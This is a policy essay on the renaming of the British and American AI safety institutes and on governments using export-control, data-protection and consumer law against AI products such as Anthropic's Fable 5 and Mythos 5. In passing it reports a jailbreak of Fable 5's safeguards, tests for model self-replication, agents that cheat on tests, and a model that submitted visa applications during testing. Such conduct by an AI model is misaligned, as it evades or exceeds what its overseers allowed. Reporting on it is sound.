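Since early 2025, their governments have renamed the British institute once and the American one twice. A new name doesn't always mean a change in written remit, budget or publications, so each is worth checking separately.

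### Britain drops "Safety"

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the British institute, said it would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the work would not change, but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

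Kyle defended the change ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He said the new name better described the priorities that the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

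The institute's publications mostly support Kyle. In May 2024 it published tests of five models, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act as agents, and how easily users could get around the models' safeguards. Later that year it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It addressed bias only occasionally. In February 2024, for example, it pointed out that image generators asked for "a poor white person" mostly drew people who were not white.

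After the change, the institute still studied risks beyond crime and national security. In April 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers. That summer its researchers and academic colleagues reported an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the institute was still studying misinformation, one of the social harms on Sunak's list. In December 2025 it reported that about a third of British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, listed human oversight of autonomous systems among the aims of a new £5 million research fund, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

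The written remit, however, no longer covered bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut it, and that it was unclear whether they still had a plan for it. Kyle responded by pointing to his department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking AI systems) and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that opened in 2023 with about £400,000 to award. The institute tests general-purpose models before release and Britain's equality regulator does not, so the institute's staff were the officials best placed to find bias in a model before employers and banks started using it.

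The institute received no extra money with its new name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. The institute is a directorate of the department, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament.

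Kyle may have had reasons for the new name besides accuracy. He announced it the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and the Trump administration disliked the language of AI safety. There is no direct evidence that this influenced him. The emphasis on security probably also helped the institute work with the intelligence agencies. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

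### The American remit before and after June 2025

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. According to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the institute's remit covered the full range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. In May 2024, NIST described two principles behind the institute's strategy: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science.

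Under President Donald Trump, officials began changing the institute's remit before they renamed it. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Lutnick as saying that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

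The table compares the two remits. The right-hand column still describes the centre in late 2026, because officials have barely changed its list of tasks since June 2025.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
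| Guidance | Practices for AI safety | Practices for AI security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Models that developers agree to share | Models that developers agree to share, and foreign models |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Adversaries' capabilities, hidden backdoors, malign influence and the state of competition |
| Other governments | Cooperation with other safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and securing US dominance of standards |
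| Power over companies | None | None |

The 2025 remit dropped public safety and individual rights from its list of risks. A companion chatbot that fails a suicidal user was arguably a public safety risk under the 2024 remit but is hard to place in the 2025 one. The word "demonstrable" may also exclude dangers not yet seen in practice, like a model escaping its developers' control, although the phrase "such as" leaves officials room to add new risks.

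Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the announcement a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead described it as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

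The testing record fits MacKenzie's view. The old institute's joint tests with Britain in late 2024 already focused on biology, cyberattacks and software development, so there was little published work on individual rights to lose. Companies also kept sharing their models. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. A task force of national security officials, formed under the institute's old name, still gives feedback on the results.

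Carvao's view fits the publications better. The two model evaluations the institute published in late 2024 were of American models, while most of those the centre has published since June 2025 are of Chinese models, beginning with several from DeepSeek. The centre's new remit calls for such evaluations.

The last two tasks reflect the Commerce Department's priorities, since a trade department would naturally worry about foreign regulation and technical standards. But the host agency can't account for the change, because it stayed the same. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would continue to operate within NIST. The same department sponsored a safety institute under one president and a centre for innovation under the next, which suggests that the administration's wishes mattered more. The change was easier because there was no statute that Lutnick had to ask Congress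 to amend.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in new correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the executive order applies the term in federal documents to everything the law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including a spam filter.

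Agencies complied quickly. By the following afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its 2017 web page on AI to *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST page lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Of the three renamings, this one changed the written remit least.

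The order could still affect the law later, because it also requires the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley names several laws that might need amending, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, laws that now cover ordinary software for screening job applicants might no longer do so. There is no sign that the administration intends this. Wiley expects the proposal to follow Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he discussed model testing and cybersecurity and opposed new international structures that could constrain innovation.

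Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. A company that builds a hiring tool may now have to follow a state law on AI and federal guidance on SI, and work out that both cover the same product.

### Budget and leadership

Press reports of the American centre's budget appear to differ. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put it at about $15 million, with Britain spending almost six times as much.

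Both comparisons can be right. Congress had provided the centre with $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a federal technology fund had lent it another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. Half of that loan brings the 2026 total to $15 million. Britain's £66 million for 2025/26 is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, or 5.9 times as much. By November the American fiscal year and the loan had both ended. Britain's £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million left without the loan.

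The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI plan, and $26 million a year for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP also calculated that the centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain.

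The new remit therefore gave the centre more work, such as tracking foreign models, on roughly the same budget. The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

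Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington but finds that they have little influence. The centre had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both in June 2026 (see the next section). Senior White House and Treasury officials, business leaders and the Commerce Secretary argued over the decision, and the test results seem to have had little effect on it. Britain's institute has no power over companies either, but it has more than three times the staff and closer links to other parts of government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

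The White House has since taken a more direct role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start reporting to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press (AP), citing two former officials, described the arrangement as informal. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

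The early signs on openness are poor. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, although the administration had agreed in September to settle the group's lawsuit over them. In practice the White House now partly hosts the centre, but this role isn't set out in any law or published remit.

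### What the American centre still publishes

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Members of Congress began asking about it in August. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

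NIST lists several newer items on the centre's pages, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The pages also include guidance on handling incidents during model training and testing. This guidance uses the term "super intelligence", so it must date from after the September order. The centre is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do.

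Apart from one piece of joint work with the British institute, the newer items cover Chinese models or testing methods. Most likely, the halt applied only to reports on American models, or officials relaxed it for Chinese ones. The public can more easily read an official American assessment of a Chinese model than of an American one. The centre has tested American models too, but it mostly shares those results with their developers and other agencies.

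British evaluators have filled some of this gap. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre.

The centre's other publications are also broader than its remit suggests. The incident guidance and a research post about AI agents that cheat on tests both concern models that misbehave on their own, which is neither a foreign threat nor one of the three risks the remit names. The staff evidently believe the remit allows this work, although it never mentions loss of control.

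### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have made different choices about where to put their institutes and what to ask of them.

| Country | Body and start date | Host | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guides for companies on evaluating and attacking their own systems |
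| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which became the national institute in May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing, safe design and AI-generated content |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | State electronics research institute | Evaluating risks, including misuse and loss of control |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Federal industry department | Funding research, with C$50 million over five years |
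| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, working through universities | Bias, deepfakes, privacy and testing tools |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinating four existing technical bodies |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | A network of universities and state-backed institutes | Research and representing China abroad |
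| Australia | AI Safety Institute, early 2026 | Federal industry department | Testing, and advising on gaps in existing laws |

India's institute works on bias, a subject that Britain's institute dropped. Models trained mostly on English text serve many of India's languages and social groups badly, and deepfakes worried its politicians during the 2024 election. The institute's priorities therefore probably reflect local concerns more than any theory of AI risk. Australia's institute has the task most relevant to orphaned risks, because it is supposed to tell ministers and regulators where existing laws fall short.

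Most of the institutes belong to ministries for industry or technology, as in the United States, but have kept "safety" in their names. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" would be hard to translate into some languages. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, and the French *sécurité* covers much of both.

The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. Nine governments and the EU met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the American institute as the first chair. By the end of 2025 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still compare testing methods, and under the new name the network has published a list of practices and open questions on evaluation. The new name describes that technical work fairly well, and the United States could stay in a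 network about measurement more comfortably than in one about safety.

### The Federal Security Agency, 1939 to 1953

The AI institutes' new names are too recent to show lasting effects, but the US government tried something similar in 1939. Cuéllar's *“Securing” the Nation* (2009) studies the Federal Security Agency, which President Franklin Roosevelt created that April using a limited power to reorganise the government. The agency took the Public Health Service from the Treasury and the Office of Education from the Interior Department, and absorbed the previously independent Social Security Board. The FDA joined from the Department of Agriculture in 1940, and the 1938 Act it enforced did not change.

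In the 1930s "security" often meant protection from poverty, illness and unemployment. As war approached, Roosevelt also used the word for national defence. Cuéllar argues that he blurred the two meanings deliberately. Many Southern Democrats and Republicans disliked his social programmes but would vote for a stronger military, so they had a reason to fund an agency that appeared to do both. Oscar Ewing, who ran the agency after the war, even described confidence in the contents of a can of food as "real security".

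The agency's work changed too. It trained workers for war industries, policed prostitution to protect soldiers from disease, and secretly funded research on biological weapons. The FDA told its staff in a newsletter that few people did more for the armed forces than those who "guard the entrance to the alimentary canal". Cuéllar counted mentions of war, conflict or defence in the agency's annual reports. The summary of the 1940 report had about one every two pages, twice the rate in the summary for the Federal Works Agency, which Roosevelt had created in the same reorganisation.

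From 1940 to 1945, the combined budgets of the four main bureaus rose by about a third after inflation, and the Public Health Service's budget quintupled. The Federal Works Agency's funding collapsed, and the government later abolished it. The war explains part of this difference, since the army needed doctors and healthy recruits more than new post offices.

The Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers, also had "security" in its name and presented itself as a war agency protecting the food supply. But it had few ties to the military, and Congress still cut its programmes severely. Cuéllar thinks the Federal Security Agency succeeded because the reorganisation also brought a layer of political appointees to direct the bureaus, staff to promote their work, and actual defence duties.

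James Q. Wilson was more sceptical that such reorganisations change much. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that bringing these bureaus into the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which succeeded the agency in 1953, made little difference because each kept its own culture, profession and supporters in Congress. Cuéllar replies that Wilson ignored the 14 years the bureaus had already spent together.

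The history also suggests that the word "security" has no fixed effect on an agency's older duties. Roosevelt used it broadly to protect health and welfare programmes. When the Coast Guard moved to Homeland Security in 2003, the word had a narrow meaning that favoured counterterrorism over inspections. Kyle and Lutnick both used the narrow meaning.

If Cuéllar is right about what made the Federal Security Agency work, the three officials who now answer to the White House are a better guide to what CAISSI will do than its three names.

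## Borrowed powers: using laws written for something else

In June 2026 CAISI (now CAISSI) could test Anthropic's newest models but had no power to take one off the market, and no other American agency had a law written for that purpose. When officials decided that two of the models were dangerous, they used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. This is a borrowed power, meaning authority written for one problem and used on another that no law fits. The FDA used one in 1937, when it seized a poisonous medicine because a word on its label was misleading.

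A borrowed power lets a government act quickly on a harm that no mandate covers. But officials must describe the harm in the older law's terms and can use only its remedies.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, President Trump dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people wanted to make the review compulsory. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured a voluntary 30-day review.

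Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as part of the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

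### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

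Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally restricts exports through published rules, but this kind of letter lets it privately notify one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic order was broader than any before it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

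Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to all foreigners, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

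The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. The rule treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. It is meant for cases like a visiting engineer who learns a secret chip design in California and could take the knowledge home. The rule doesn't count citizens or permanent residents as foreigners.

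Anthropic had no way to apply such a rule to its customers. The R Street Institute points out that people sign up for an AI service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality, and that they can disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic would also have needed to know the citizenship of everyone using its models at corporate customers. It could perhaps have built passport checks in a few weeks, but the ban applied that evening. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose for the company.

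If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, an American criminal could have kept using both models and passed the answers to anyone abroad. The order therefore addressed the hacking risk only because Anthropic couldn't follow it as written.

### Whether using a model is an export

The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as technology under the rule, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back.

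The Bureau of Industry and Security has interpreted "release" narrowly. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that existing law did not already cover such use.

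The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so access can transfer something valuable even if the weights never move. But the export rules reach the opposite result for a similar risk in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, although a skilled person can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

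Rozenshtein suggests another route. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks, so a model's instructions for making such software might count as technology. This would justify controls on particular answers, but the letter covered the models themselves. A ban on every use of a model would need a further argument that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous uses.

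Other laws fitted no better. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, saying it burdened innovation. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The case for the order therefore looks reasonable for Anthropic employees who handle the weights, but weak for almost everyone else it affected. Applying it only to those employees might have backfired, because some of them were researchers who could help fix the fault.

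### The danger in dispute and the July restoration

Sacks, explaining the government's position, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort.

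Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about the flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. A security researcher who reviewed the findings told the press that the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Neither side has yet published enough detail for the public to judge who was right about the jailbreak. The unequal treatment is easier to establish, and it weakens the government's case even if the jailbreak was serious.

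On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An attached list named the companies and agencies that no longer needed a licence, and Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The export rules do not define an adequate safeguard for an AI model, so the department had used a licence requirement about nationality to bargain over safety.

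The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order went beyond what the export-control statute and other laws allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger generally must show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), and no judge has decided whether using a model remotely is an export.

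### Licensing in practice

On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

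The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, in which officials decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it first and when the public may have it. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute largely agrees with it on this point. The institute describes the Anthropic order as the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, with less process than the voluntary scheme.

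The evidence is limited to three models from two companies in one month. OpenAI could legally have refused, and it is hard to tell how much of its decision came from fear of an export order and how much from wanting to keep a good relationship with an important customer. Still, any developer can now expect that the department could shut down its product within hours. A company that takes this seriously will ask officials before a launch, even if the law doesn't require it.

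If this is a licensing system, it lacks the parts of licensing that protect applicants. A company applying to the FDA can read the standard its drug has to meet. If the agency refuses approval, it must give reasons, and the company can challenge the refusal in court. A model developer is subject to a confidential framework and has no right of appeal. Defenders of the government's approach can fairly answer that models improve faster than Congress legislates. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so without published rules or judicial review. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism. The bills that would create such a power are discussed with the other proposals for closing the gaps.

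### Outside auditors by 31 December

The administration's next step didn't rely on any statute. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The companies' promises included strong internal controls and outside auditors, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

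Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to manage the government's response to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its leaders also include the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the Force took its first action, telling companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

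*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the Force and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no date by which an auditor must finish any work, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

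The deadlines have no legal force of their own. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor describing the accord as nonbinding, and the White House announced the dates in a post on X. Three older laws might still give the deadlines some effect.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can be deceptive. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made this argument about safety pledges that the Biden administration had obtained from AI companies. The argument is weaker for promises about auditors. The FTC must show that a claim would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has hired an auditor. The FTC also does not appear to have tested the argument on the 2023 pledges,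 though the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, contends in its comments to the agency (EPIC, 2026) that every company that made them failed to keep them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is also a vice chair of the Force, so he would be enforcing an arrangement he helped to run.

Securities law could apply if a listed company such as Google, Meta or Nvidia told investors that it had an auditor when it didn't. California's law on frontier models is probably the most useful of the three, because the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own safety plan. If a developer wrote the auditor into its plan, keeping that promise would become a duty under state law. This would be odd, since the administration wants to override state AI laws.

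Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed the accord on television, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). The memory of June probably puts more pressure on the companies. The Force warned them that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", and everyone involved knew how quickly Lutnick had acted.

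### Data protection in Italy

European regulators have borrowed a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been in force since 2018 and covers almost any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use this information and must explain what it does with it. National authorities can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, so an order to stop processing that data effectively shuts it down.

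Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting vast amounts of personal data to train its models, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored service on 28 April, after publishing clearer notices, letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training and asking Italian users to confirm their age. It said it was technically unable to correct false statements, so it offered to delete them instead. The remedies dealt well with transparency, which is what the law is about, but did much less about the chatbot's false statements.

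The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The four-week temporary ban had already led OpenAI to change the product, so it achieved more than the three-year formal case.

Replika, an AI companion made by the American company Luka, is a clearer example of a law being stretched to cover a new risk. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data because the chatbot made sexual remarks to minors and could harm emotionally fragile people. Data-protection law has no rule against either, so the Garante argued from contract law. Luka's legal basis for handling users' data was its contract with them, and minors cannot make such contracts under Italian law, so the processing was unlawful. That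 argument protects children but not a lonely adult who signs a valid contract and becomes dependent on the chatbot. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because its age checks were still inadequate.

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored them in China. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after its request, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website. A fine has little effect on a company with no European office or assets. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, got further with a narrower complaint. It opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its answers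 could be false, and closed it when the company promised better warnings.

Italy could act alone in these cases because none of the companies had a main European establishment at the time. A company that has one answers mainly to the authority in that country. OpenAI set up in Ireland in February 2024, and the Garante later passed its file to the Irish regulator. Companies can therefore choose their lead authority by deciding where to set up, much as American banks once chose a supervisor.

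### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

In the United States, the FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" practices in nearly every industry. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. These terms are broad enough to cover many uses of AI.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Acting on these, staff followed customers, accused them in front of their families and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC does not enforce the main civil rights laws, so in December 2023 it treated the accusations as substantial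 injuries that shoppers could not avoid. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images and any algorithms it had built with them.

The settlement included no fine because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. But it can make companies follow detailed rules, and that remedy suited the Rite Aid case. The order came three years after the company had stopped using the system, and Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

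Later cases rely more on deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* describes one against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate although independent tests showed much lower accuracy. Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over misleading promises about cash advances, a case that had little to do with AI beyond the company's name and chatbot. The FTC's policy at the time was to enforce existing law against AI companies the same way as against others.

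Companion chatbots are harder to fit into existing law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and how they make money from users' attention. It used its power to study industries, which lets it demand information but not order changes to a product. To go further, it would need to show a false claim, such as a chatbot saying it is a licensed therapist, or an unfair injury. If a company offers companionship without making false claims and a user becomes dependent on the chatbot, the FTC would have to prove that the product caused the harm and that the user could not reasonably have avoided it.

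States have similar laws and sometimes act first. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about how safe its chatbots were for children. The company had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while facing private lawsuits and pressure from officials.

The FTC's terms are so broad that what they cover also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 it penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts Ferguson's argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that punishing a general-purpose tool for what others might do with it stretched the agency's authority. Under his chairmanship the FTC reversed the order,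 according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. By October 2026 the agency held that companies are responsible under consumer law for the actions of their AI agents. That could help with some harms by agents, but it would still require a particular company's agent and a particular injury, and the outage caused by thousands of separate users' agents doesn't meet those requirements. Criminal law against hacking, which Trump's June order told prosecutors to prioritise, may cover even less, since it generally requires a person who meant to break in.

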